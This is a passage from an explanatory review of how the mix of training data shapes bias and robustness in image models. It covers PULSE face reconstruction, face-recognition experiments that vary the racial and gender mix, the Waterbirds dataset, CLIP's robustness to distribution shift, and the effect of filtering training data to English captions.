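In a hypothetical example, the visible cue appears in 80% of minority faces and 20% of majority faces, so it is four times as likely in the minority, and its absence is four times as likely in the majority. The table shows the share of each group's faces that get their own group's value.

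| Training mix | Rule | Minority restored correctly | Majority restored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | Most likely value | 0% | 100% |
| 95/5 | Random draw | 14% | 95% |
| 50/50 | Most likely value | 80% | 80% |
| 50/50 | Random draw | 68% | 68% |

Both the sample and the rule affect the results. With the skewed sample, changing the rule raises the minority's figure from 0% to 14%. Balancing the sample raises it much further but lowers the majority's. With the balanced sample, the random draw is the less accurate rule for both groups.

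### PULSE and the photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020, someone gave a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that turns a tiny picture of a face into a detailed one. The program produced a white man's face, which started a public argument about this question.

*PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes the program, which uses StyleGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic face. PULSE generates a face from a random list, shrinks it to the size of the input and measures the difference between the two. It then adjusts the list to reduce the difference, and repeats these steps until the shrunken face nearly matches the input. Very different faces can shrink to the same few pixels, so the matching test cannot identify the right one. The face PULSE finds depends on which faces StyleGAN tends to generate and on the route the search takes.

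Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the training data. StyleGAN had learned from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr photographs in which most people are white, and LeCun predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if engineers trained it on photographs from Senegal. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, objected that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to bias in datasets. The artist Mario Klingemann pointed to the search as a cause, and got more varied faces from the same pixels by starting the search from different random points. PULSE's developers thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data but did not rule out other causes.

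The later experiment by Laszkiewicz and colleagues partly supports both sides. For DDRM, balancing the training sample roughly halved the rate of restoring faces as the wrong race. Switching from DDRM to posterior sampling, a method that approximates random draws, reduced that rate about as much, even with the skewed sample. PULSE still favoured some groups after balanced training, so bias can apparently come from its search as well as from the sample.

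### What would count as a fair reconstruction

In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) asked what a fair method should achieve when the input doesn't settle which group a person belongs to. One natural requirement is that people in every group have the same chance of being restored as members of their own group. Random draws from the skewed sample fail this test badly, with a 14% chance for the minority and a 95% chance for the majority.

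The same draws pass a different test, which Jalal and colleagues call conditional proportional representation. For each damaged picture, the restored faces must fall into each group as often as the true faces behind such pictures do. In the example, 17% of the faces with the cue belong to the minority, and so do 17% of the draws. About 4.3% of all faces are minority faces restored as majority faces, and another 4.3% are majority faces restored as minority ones. But because the minority is so small, these mistakes affect 86% of its members and only 5% of the majority.

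Jalal and colleagues argue for the second test mainly because it doesn't require anyone to define the groups. Whether South Asians and East Asians are one group or two is a matter of convention, and a method that gives equal accuracy to Asians as a whole may have to treat South Asians unequally. They proved that no method can guarantee equal accuracy without knowing the grouping. But sampling from the posterior achieves conditional proportional representation for every possible grouping at once, because it reproduces the probabilities of individual faces.

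That guarantee assumes that the method has learned how common each kind of face is in the population where it is used. If it learned from a skewed sample, the draws reproduce the sample's proportions. In a town where half the people belong to the minority, the draws in the example would restore only about 9% of all faces as minority faces. The error is largest when the picture contains the least information, which may be why the skewed set had such a strong effect in Laszkiewicz and colleagues' test with averaged faces.

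## Controlled experiments that change only the training mix

Researchers can more easily settle an argument like the one over PULSE when they can train the same network on different samples. They keep the network's design, the training procedure and the total number of photographs roughly fixed, change how many photographs come from each population, and test every version on the same new photographs. If one version recognises Asian faces better than another, the difference must come from the samples, apart from some random variation between training runs.

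Comparing finished systems can't show that the training mix causes the differences in accuracy between populations, because the systems differ in many other ways. Experiments that change only the mix reduce this problem, but replacing white faces with Asian ones also changes the lighting, sharpness and poses. The networks in these experiments also learn from less data than those in real use. Most of the face experiments below used around 100,000 photographs or fewer, whereas the most accurate face networks learn from millions.

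### Replacing white faces with Asian ones

Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) ran a simple version of the experiment in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*, using VGG-Face, a 16-layer network trained to identify people in photographs. Its original training sample was about 87% white, 10% black and 2% Asian, and it identified white faces significantly better than Asian ones. The researchers retrained the network on three new samples, each with 304 people and roughly 105,000 photographs. One was all white, one was all Asian, and one was half white and half Asian.

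They then tested each network on 200 new people, 100 of each race. They kept each network's features fixed and trained only a new last layer to identify these people, so the skew could affect the result only through the features. The all-white network was more accurate on white faces, by 0.56 standard deviations of accuracy across people, and the all-Asian network was more accurate on Asian faces, by 0.38. Both results held with two other loss functions designed for uneven samples. So the advantage reversed with the training sample, as in the 1991 simulations by O'Toole and colleagues.

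The half-and-half network showed no significant difference between the races, but its true gap could still be as large as the one in the all-Asian network. The measured gap was 0.16 standard deviations, and with 100 people of each race the margin of error is about 0.28.

Tian and colleagues also examined where the original network placed faces in feature space. White faces were the most spread out, as in the small autoassociative networks. The farther a face was from the average of all the faces, the more accurately the network identified it, with a correlation of 0.58. But the number of training examples doesn't fully explain how spread out each group was, because black faces were closer together than Asian ones even though the original sample contained about four times as many black people as Asian people.

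Seeing many faces of one race may not be enough to produce the effect. In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained to recognise individuals were less accurate on faces of a less familiar race. Networks trained to classify objects did not show this drop, even when they also learned to detect faces and had the same amount of experience with faces. Similarly, in the experiments on people, practice at telling individuals apart had more effect than exposure alone.

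Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, varied the amount of training instead of the mix. They trained 1,224 networks on white adult faces only, using from 2 to 1,000 people and from one to 300 photographs of each. They scored each network by the chance that it rated two photographs of the same person as more similar than photographs of two different people, so guessing gives 0.5. On average, scores were higher for white faces than for Asian faces by 0.016 in networks trained on fewer than ten photographs and by 0.175 in those trained on 10,000 or more. Accuracy on Asian faces also improved with more training, but much more slowly.

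More data from the majority group can therefore help a minority group and still widen the gap between them. But Guy and colleagues trained no networks on Asian faces and tested each race with only 80 pairs. If the Asian pairs happened to be harder, the gap would also grow with training, because a network that barely beats guessing does about equally badly on easy and hard pairs.

### Equal numbers and unequal accuracy

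In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) tested whether a balanced training sample removes the gap in accuracy between groups. They used BUPT-Balancedface, a training set with 7,000 people in each of four groups, labelled African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They first trained networks on one group at a time, then tested how accurately each network classified pairs of photographs as showing the same person or different people, using 6,000 pairs from each group. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs with ArcFace, a training method that pushes the features of different people apart.

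| Trained on | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African faces | 85.5% | 75.0% | 82.4% | 80.9% |
| Asian faces | 58.6% | 71.8% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| Caucasian faces | 71.5% | 76.4% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Indian faces | 61.2% | 68.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |

Each of these networks did best on the group it was trained on. But the network trained on Caucasian faces was the best at recognising Asian faces, followed by the one trained on African faces, and the same was true of the three other training methods in the study. This may be partly because the face tends to fill more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs, so a network trained on them has to handle a change in framing as well as in population.

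The researchers then compared 89 mixes of the four groups, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. With equal shares, accuracy was 80.7% on Caucasian pairs, 75.3% on Indian pairs and 71.7% on both Asian and African pairs. The margin of error on each figure is about one percentage point, so equal shares did not produce equal accuracy. When African faces made up 40% of the sample and the other groups 20% each, the gap between Caucasian and African pairs shrank from 9.0 points to 5.8, and average accuracy rose slightly.

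Averaging the results for 22 of these mixes, in which each group made up 20% to 40% of the people, gives a rough dose-response curve for each group.

| Group's share of the training sample | Accuracy on African pairs | Accuracy on Asian pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| 25% | 72.2% | 72.0% |
| 30% | 72.8% | 71.7% |
| 35% | 73.0% | 71.1% |
| 40% | 74.5% | 71.6% |

Doubling the African share raised accuracy on African pairs by about 3 points, although each figure for a 40% share comes from a single network. Doubling the Asian share made no difference, so in this range, more Asian photographs of the same kind would not have closed the gap.

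Gwilliam and colleagues also argue that a sample with 30% African faces is fairer than a balanced one, because the variance of the four accuracies was 8.2 rather than 13.5. But replacing some of the African people in that sample with Indian people, fewer than 2% of the total, raised the variance to 12.2. Since such a small change has such a large effect, whichever of the 89 mixes has the lowest variance will have it partly by chance.

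Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, found that training on equal numbers of men and women also failed to make accuracy equal. They trained six kinds of network on photographs of celebrities, using 11 mixes that ranged from all women to all men. They tested each network by giving it one photograph and checking whether the one it picked as most similar, from all the other test photographs, showed the same person. After balanced training, the networks were more accurate on men, and the gap closed only when about 90% of the people in the training sample were women.

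The researchers also tested untrained networks with random weights, and these too matched photographs of men more accurately. The training mix can't explain that result, so men must be easier to match in this collection for some other reason. One possibility is that women's hair and make-up vary more from one photograph to the next.

Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, point out that groups with equal numbers of people in a dataset can still differ in head pose, brightness, image quality and labelling mistakes. Some photographs in one widely used collection are labelled as the wrong person, and a network trained on them learns to ignore real differences between people.

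To see how much the test photographs matter, they selected sharp, well-lit, roughly frontal ones from that collection, corrected many of its labels, and used the same matching threshold for every group. On an older "balanced" test set drawn from the same collection, the network wrongly matched photographs of two different Asian women about 53 times as often as photographs of two different white men. With the selected photographs, this ratio fell to 16. For black women, it fell only from 36 to 30.

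"Equal numbers" can refer to people or to photographs. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each group and ten photographs of each person. They then added 12,500 photographs to one group, using either five more photographs of each existing person or photographs of 1,250 new people. Extra photographs of existing people raised accuracy more than new people did in all but one combination of training and test group, probably because they help a network learn how much one face can change with pose and lighting.

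The makeup of the test set also affects the result. When someone searches a database for a face, most false matches are with members of the same group, so a group with few people in the database has fewer chances of a false match. Cherepanova and colleagues found that this can hide the effect of a skewed training sample. If engineers randomly split one skewed collection into training and test photographs, the minority is harder for the network to recognise but also has fewer lookalikes in the search. The two effects can partly or completely cancel out, making the network appear fairer than it is.

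### Waterbirds

Cows on grass and camels on sand are the usual illustration of a spurious feature, but ordinary photographs are a poor way to test for one. A cow on a beach may also be farther from the camera or in brighter light, so there are several possible reasons for a mistake. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to control the pairing of animal and background. They took birds from one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes of land or water from another. A classifier has to say whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. The training sample has 4,795 pictures:

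| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these pictures. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time and wrong about every bird in the two rare groups. In the test pictures, half of each kind of bird appear on each background. As *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) explains, researchers usually weight the test groups by their training shares when they report average accuracy. The result is roughly the accuracy an ordinary held-out test would give.

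In the original experiments, a standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on its worst group, even though it had labelled every training picture correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. When the researchers stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Even on the training pictures, this network classified only 7.1% of its worst group correctly, so it was apparently relying almost entirely on the background. With a strong penalty on large weights, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. All three networks had the same training mix, so the mix alone does not determine how badly a network fails.

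Having more rare examples does not guarantee that a network will classify them accurately. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to tell blond hair from dark hair in CelebA's photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 training photographs, about 25 times as many as the smallest group in Waterbirds, but worst-group accuracy was only 41.1%. The comparison is imperfect, because blond men were a smaller share of their sample (0.9%, against 1.2% for the smallest group in Waterbirds) and the two tasks differ in other ways.

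Researchers still use Waterbirds widely, as in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), but methods for repairing classifiers have greatly raised the scores. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for one method that uses group labels.

Such scores may partly depend on which species are in the rare groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested repaired networks after changing the mix of species within the minority group. Worst-group accuracy fell noticeably for most methods, and by about 34.7% for one that had scored slightly higher than the others on the original pictures. Balancing birds and backgrounds does not protect a network against a shift in another feature, such as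 the mix of species.

### How much a few exceptions help

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which bird and background matched in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training pictures, and on another version with a plain grey background. They tested each network on the usual backgrounds and on grey.

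| Training pictures | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% agreement | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% agreement | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% agreement | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey background | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The bird networks' worst-group accuracy fell by 18 points as agreement rose from 50% to 95%, and by another 35 points from 95% to 100%. In the earlier example of cows and camels, a rule based on class averages is already down to 10% accuracy on the hard group at 95% agreement, and loses only about one more point at 100%. The few exceptions present at 95% agreement helped the bird networks much more than they helped that rule.

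The reasoning about covered faces suggests why. At 95% agreement, the background favours one label by 19 to 1, which the bird's appearance can still outweigh. At 99% the odds are 99 to 1, and at 100% no appearance could outweigh the background. Real networks don't give the background unlimited weight, which is probably why the worst group still scored 38.4%.

On grey backgrounds, the networks were about equally accurate whatever the training mix. They had learned to distinguish the birds, but the pasted scenes interfered with their answers. This suggests that the mix mainly affected how much weight the last layer gave to the background. However, the networks had already been trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that includes many birds, so they didn't need to learn everything about birds from Waterbirds.

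The last row of the table suggests that spurious correlations don't explain every failure. A network trained on grey pictures could not have learned to associate water with waterbirds, but its worst-group accuracy on the usual backgrounds was only 75.2%, about the same as with 95% agreement. Unfamiliar backgrounds can apparently reduce accuracy as much as misleading ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar curve in smaller networks they trained from scratch. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder to recognise, such as a car or a truck, in its bottom half. The networks had to label the bottom half. When each digit always appeared with the same kind of object in training, the networks relied on the digit and mislabelled every picture in the worst group of mismatched test pictures. When 1% or 5% of the training pictures broke this pairing, the networks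 learned to recognise the bottom half well.

The face networks also gained most from the first few minority examples. In the experiment by Cherepanova and colleagues, accuracy on men or women dropped most steeply when that group was almost or completely absent from the training sample. Once a group made up 10% of the sample, about 400 people, adding more people from it helped less. Because the total was fixed, we can't tell from the experiment whether a network needs a 10% share or a few hundred people. The difference matters for samples of millions, where 10% is far more than a few hundred people.

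For some groups, accuracy barely depends on their share of the sample. This was true of older patients in the chest X-ray experiment by Alloula and colleagues, and of Asian pairs in the mixes above. Age may have been of little use in classifying the X-rays, while the Asian face photographs may have had faults that adding more of them could not correct. A flat curve can therefore mean that a group is already well served or that more of the same data will not help it.

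### Synthetic faces

Synthetic faces could separate race from the quality of the photographs, because a computer can give every group the same lighting, poses and number of pictures. *Independent Control of Race and Identity Information Reveals the Hidden Structure* used this kind of control in an experiment on people, with identity matched across races. The researchers used three-dimensional models of Caucasian, Asian and African faces, added an invented "alien" race that no participant had seen, and varied only the shape typical of each race. If a network were trained on different mixes of such faces, the groups would differ only in that shape.

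*SynthFaces* (2026) presents a large set of synthetic training faces with a balanced mix of groups. Of the networks it compares, the one trained on these faces was the fairest, meaning its errors were spread most evenly across groups. That network's average accuracy on five standard tests was 76.4%, which the paper attributes to an earlier stage of training. The tests are skewed toward white faces, which make up between 63% and 88% of their pairs.

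High error rates can make a network look fair on measures that divide one group's error rate by another's. A network with error rates of 20% and 30% has a ratio of 1.5. A network with rates of 1% and 3% has a ratio of 3, even though it makes far fewer errors on both groups. The comparison with networks trained on real photographs also changes the realism of the faces, not just the mix. A cleaner experiment would train the same network on balanced and skewed versions of the synthetic set.

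The program that generates the faces has a training sample too. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) tested face recognition on synthetic faces from a network trained on FFHQ, the collection of mostly white faces also used for PULSE. The generated faces reproduced the collection's racial mix, so the researchers selected a sample that matched the racial shares in the 2020 US Census. Selection corrects the number of faces from each group but cannot add variety that the generator never learned. A recognition system might confuse two synthetic black faces because the generator made them too similar.

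## Experiments with web-scale training sets

Engineers can avoid some of the gaps in a small sample by training on hundreds of millions of images from the web. These images include sketches, paintings, blurry photographs and pictures from most countries, so an input is rarely of an entirely new kind. A group with a tiny share of the collection may still have thousands of examples. Networks trained this way are more accurate under many distribution shifts, but they remain less accurate on things that rarely appear on the web.

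### Captions as prototypes

The best-known network of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and trained on 400 million images with the text that accompanied them online. One part of the network turns an image into a point in feature space, and the other turns a caption into a point in the same space. Training moves each image closer to its own caption and farther from the captions of other images.

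SigLIP, a later version that Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) studied in *No Filter*, does this with a loss of

log(1 + exp(z(b − t s)))

for every pairing of an image with a caption. Here s is the similarity of the two points, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. The number z is 1 if the caption belongs to the image and −1 if it doesn't, and the network learns the values of t (which is positive) and b. For a matching pair, the loss falls as the similarity rises. For a mismatched pair, it falls as the similarity falls.

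To use such a network as a classifier, engineers write a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat". The network assigns an image to the category whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding, so the caption embedding acts as the prototype. Engineers often write dozens of captions for each category and average their embeddings. Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because it needs no labelled examples of the categories, although the training set may contain many captioned photos of dogs.

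A caption's position still depends on the training images. Suppose n images share a caption, and every point is at distance 1 from the origin. The total similarity of the caption y to the images x_1 to x_n is

y·x_1 + … + y·x_n = y·(x_1 + … + x_n)

which is largest when y points in the direction of the average image. If 95% of the images captioned "wedding dress" show white dresses, 5% show red ones, and the two kinds are 60 degrees apart, this direction is about 2.5 degrees from the white dresses and 57.5 degrees from the red ones. With an equal mix, it would be 30 degrees from each.

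In a real network, mismatched pairs move captions away from this average, and captions that share words influence each other. This influence can help the network find a reasonable position for a caption that never occurred in training.

### Smaller losses on new versions of ImageNet

For years, researchers compared classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. They also built versions of its test set with different image distributions. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original procedure, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches from the same categories.

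*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most networks trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP lost about 6. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP's developers reported that CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted tests by up to 75%. They reasoned that a network not trained on ImageNet could not exploit spurious features specific to ImageNet.

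More accurate networks usually do better on the shifted tests too, so a fair comparison has to allow for accuracy on ImageNet itself. Researchers fit a curve, β, that predicts a network's accuracy on a shifted test from its accuracy on ImageNet, using only networks trained on ImageNet. The effective robustness of another network is then

accuracy on the shifted test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

For example, if networks that score 70% on ImageNet usually score 15% on sketches, a network that scores 70% on ImageNet and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 30 points.

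*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) reports that CLIP was not robust to artificial changes to the images, and that its robustness to natural shifts might come partly from overlap between its training data and the test data.

### Captions or images?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tested which ones explained its robustness. Earlier research had ruled out training set size alone, because training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same.

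To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one network to match the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual category labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, and both had much less than OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with the text half of OpenAI's trained network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

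They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness without its use of language. They first trained a network on the images alone from nearly 15 million Flickr photographs, teaching it to recognise altered copies of the same photograph. Searching the captions for ImageNet category names then gave them labels for 11% of the photographs, and they trained the network on those labels. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP network trained on the same photographs with their full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%.

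Changing the captions that serve as prototypes did not explain the robustness either, nor did using a similar loss on ImageNet's photographs. Fang and colleagues concluded that the robustness came almost entirely from the training data. Captions helped indirectly, because they let engineers use a wide variety of images without labelling them by hand. But the experiments don't show which property of the data matters. A network might learn more general features from varied photographs, or a large collection might include images like those in the tests.

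### Removing images that resemble the test

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with captions. The collection contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP network trained on LAION-400M recognised 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those with no close match.

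The researchers then trained new networks on about 200 million of these images plus ImageNet. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and removed every web image that resembled the sketch more closely. This removed 8.3 million images and left a collection no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet was. Training without those images lowered accuracy on sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. The removed images accounted for only about 5 points of the 36-point advantage.

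However, many drawings remained. For a test sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar dog sketches but could leave sketches of horses and cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, "renditions" (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and used most of the labels to train programs to sort the remaining images. After a similar removal for all six tests in the 2023 study, at least 6.4% of the images left were renditions.

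They then trained CLIP networks on 57 million images each. The accuracies below are averages over five tests with photographs and seven with renditions.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Removing the renditions from the training set nearly halved accuracy on renditions but barely affected accuracy on photographs. Several of the rendition tests also contained photographs. After the researchers removed these, accuracy on renditions was 17.8% for the network trained on photographs and 39.6% for the one trained on the random sample. The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs alone would close the gap.

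Photographs still helped somewhat, since networks trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. How well CLIP recognizes objects in a style therefore seems to depend mainly on whether it was trained on that style, but the 2023 results suggest that it doesn't need training examples of every object in that style.

### From sketches of cats to sketches of dogs

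In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP networks on a base set of mostly photographs and added images in other styles, keeping the final training sets comparable in size. They always tested the networks on sketches of the same categories.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
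| Four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other categories, which were possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| Four other styles and sketches of other categories, which were not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles and sketches that included the test categories | 44.3% |

Training on other styles improved sketch recognition even when the training set contained no sketches. Adding sketches of some categories then slightly reduced accuracy on sketches of the other categories, unless the categories with training sketches were not among the possible answers. The network probably learned a shortcut. If the training sketches show only a few animals, including cats but not dogs, the sketched style becomes a spurious feature that favours those animals, and the network labels a sketch of a dog "cat".

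The best network closed about 70% of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%, though its training set had no sketches of the test categories. Kempf and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the 2023 removal did so little harm, since many sketches of other things remained, but they don't rule out other causes. Their training sets had at most about 10 million images, far fewer than those of the networks they wanted to explain.

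Such transfer can also fail almost completely. In one network, accuracy on crude doodles was 46.2% for categories it had seen as doodles and 0.7% for categories it had seen only in other styles. Its inner layers processed doodles more separately from other styles, so training on paintings and photographs of an object apparently did not help it recognise a doodle of the same object.

Captions may also matter more than the 2022 experiments suggested. Kempf and colleagues found that adding styles improved both CLIP and ordinary classifiers, but CLIP consistently did better. They think the richer information in captions could be the reason.

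### How often a concept appears

A web-scale training set can include a category but have very few examples of it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) compared how often 4,029 concepts, including objects, scenes and activities, appeared in five training sets with how well networks handled them. They counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and a separate program detected it in the image.

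For ten CLIP networks, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of images)

Each tenfold increase in the number of training images of a concept adds the same number of percentage points to accuracy on that concept. If accuracy is 20% with 100 images and 30% with 1,000, then reaching 40% takes 10,000 and reaching 50% takes 100,000. The pattern persisted after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it appeared in networks trained entirely on synthetic images.

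Collecting more images of every concept may do little to narrow the accuracy gap between common and rare ones. If the same trend holds as a collection grows, ten times as many images would add 10 points for both in this example. The rare concepts would begin to catch up only when accuracy on the common ones approached its ceiling. More data in the same proportions would also do little to correct a skewed class average.

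A different web collection may not help much either, because the same concepts tend to be rare across collections. The concept counts in four of the collections had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 with one another, even though the collections differed greatly in size and filtering. More than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collection.

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP networks they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. But among the larger networks, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for the better networks.

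The study compares concepts that may differ in difficulty as well as frequency. A wormsnake is probably harder to tell from other snakes than a pizza is from other food. Changing how often a network trains on a concept is a better test of whether frequency matters. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that gives rare concepts a larger share of a CLIP-type network's training than they have in the collection. The network did better on rare categories than one trained on twice as many samples without this adjustment, and lost almost no accuracy on common ones. This is evidence that frequency itself affects accuracy. Some common categories still had low accuracy, so frequency isn't the only influence.

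### Filtering for English captions

Many developers keep only images with English captions, which changes the mix of places in a collection. Pouget and colleagues measured the effect by training SigLIP networks on three versions of a large web collection: images with English captions, images with captions in any language, and the second version with every caption translated into English. They trained three networks on each version, each using 10 billion image-caption pairs.

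| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Concepts chosen by speakers of five non-Western languages | 68.3% | 69.1% | 70.0% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

The networks trained only on English captions did best on ImageNet and worst on the landmark test. ImageNet's test photographs come mostly from a few Western countries, so its scores favor a training mix with the same emphasis and make the English filter look like an improvement. On the landmark test, a network trained on English captions labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, which looks similar, while one trained on worldwide data labelled it correctly. The first network had apparently matched the photograph to the nearest prototype among the landmarks it had learned well.

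The images account for less than half of the 5.6-point improvement on landmarks. Using captions in all languages instead of only English added about 2.3 points, and translating those captions added another 3.3. The test used English landmark names, and a network that had learned a landmark's name in Persian might not have a good prototype for the English name.

Another test shows that the filter affects the image features too. Pouget and colleagues kept the features fixed and trained a simple classifier to predict the country in which a photograph of an everyday object was taken, using up to 25 photographs from each country. It was right 23.2% of the time with features learned from English-captioned data, and 36.5% with features from the translated worldwide data. The classifier did not use the caption half of the network, so better names for the countries can't explain this difference.

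Removing the filter helped some groups more than others. On the test of concepts from five languages, accuracy improved for the Indonesian, Turkish and Mandarin concepts but hardly changed for the Tamil and Swahili ones. On photographs of household objects, the gap in accuracy between the richest and poorest homes narrowed from 32.5 to 27.4 points. The gap may still be large partly because poorer households put fewer captioned photographs online.

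The order of training also mattered. A network trained on the translated worldwide data for the first five sixths of its training and on English-captioned data for the last sixth matched the English-only network on ImageNet. It scored 45.9% on landmarks, 2.1 points higher than the English-only network, but lost most of the improvement from worldwide data. Mixing the two datasets in the same proportions throughout training gave 49.7% on landmarks and 68.9% on ImageNet.

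A test with captions in many languages isn't necessarily a test of other cultures. On one collection of 100 images from each of 36 language regions, the three kinds of network did not differ significantly when the captions were in English or translated into English. Pouget and colleagues looked at the images and found that tourists had probably taken many of the non-Western ones. Of the 100 images from the Arab world, 12 showed cars.

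### "Tokyo" and the rickshaw

An embedding can also associate an object with a place. Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, describe an image's embedding as a weighted mixture of named concepts. Their program measures how similar the image is to each concept in a fixed vocabulary and learns to ignore the less relevant ones. It then chooses the weights so that images close together in the original feature space stay close when mixtures replace their embeddings.

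The researchers applied the method to CLIP and averaged each concept's weight over the images in some ImageNet categories. The concept with the highest weight for "rickshaw" was "tokyo", ahead of "bike". The top four concepts for "volcano" included "chile" and "indonesia". Several devices with digital displays activated "casio g", which seems to refer to a brand of watch.

These associations could make a network less accurate on rickshaws in other places, much as a link between cows and grass causes mistakes when cows are on a beach, but Peirone and colleagues didn't test that. CLIP may have learned the association from web captions, or ImageNet's rickshaw photographs may really show Tokyo, in which case the description is accurate. The program also learned from ImageNet. Its mixtures lose some information, and CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was 48.0% with them, compared with 61.9% with the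 original embeddings. Comparing rickshaws photographed in several countries would show whether "tokyo" is associated with the rickshaw or the scenery.

### Multimodal chat models

Chat models that accept images usually generate text instead of choosing the nearest caption. Many use a CLIP-type network to process the image, so they could inherit gaps in its features. They also learn from much other text and many other images, which could compensate for some of those gaps.

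*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) compared how accurately two such models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, recognize different emotions with how common the emotions' names are in English and Chinese. Both models did worse on emotions with rarer names, such as contempt and helplessness, and the correlation was statistically significant in both languages. This resembles the pattern for CLIP, but word frequency is only a rough substitute for the number of training images, and contempt may be harder to see in a face than happiness.

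Both models are also older than today's leading ones. The result is a reason to test newer chat models on rare categories, but it doesn't show that they have the same weakness. Nor is it evidence of how well they recognise objects and places from other cultures.

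## Audits of face recognition systems in use

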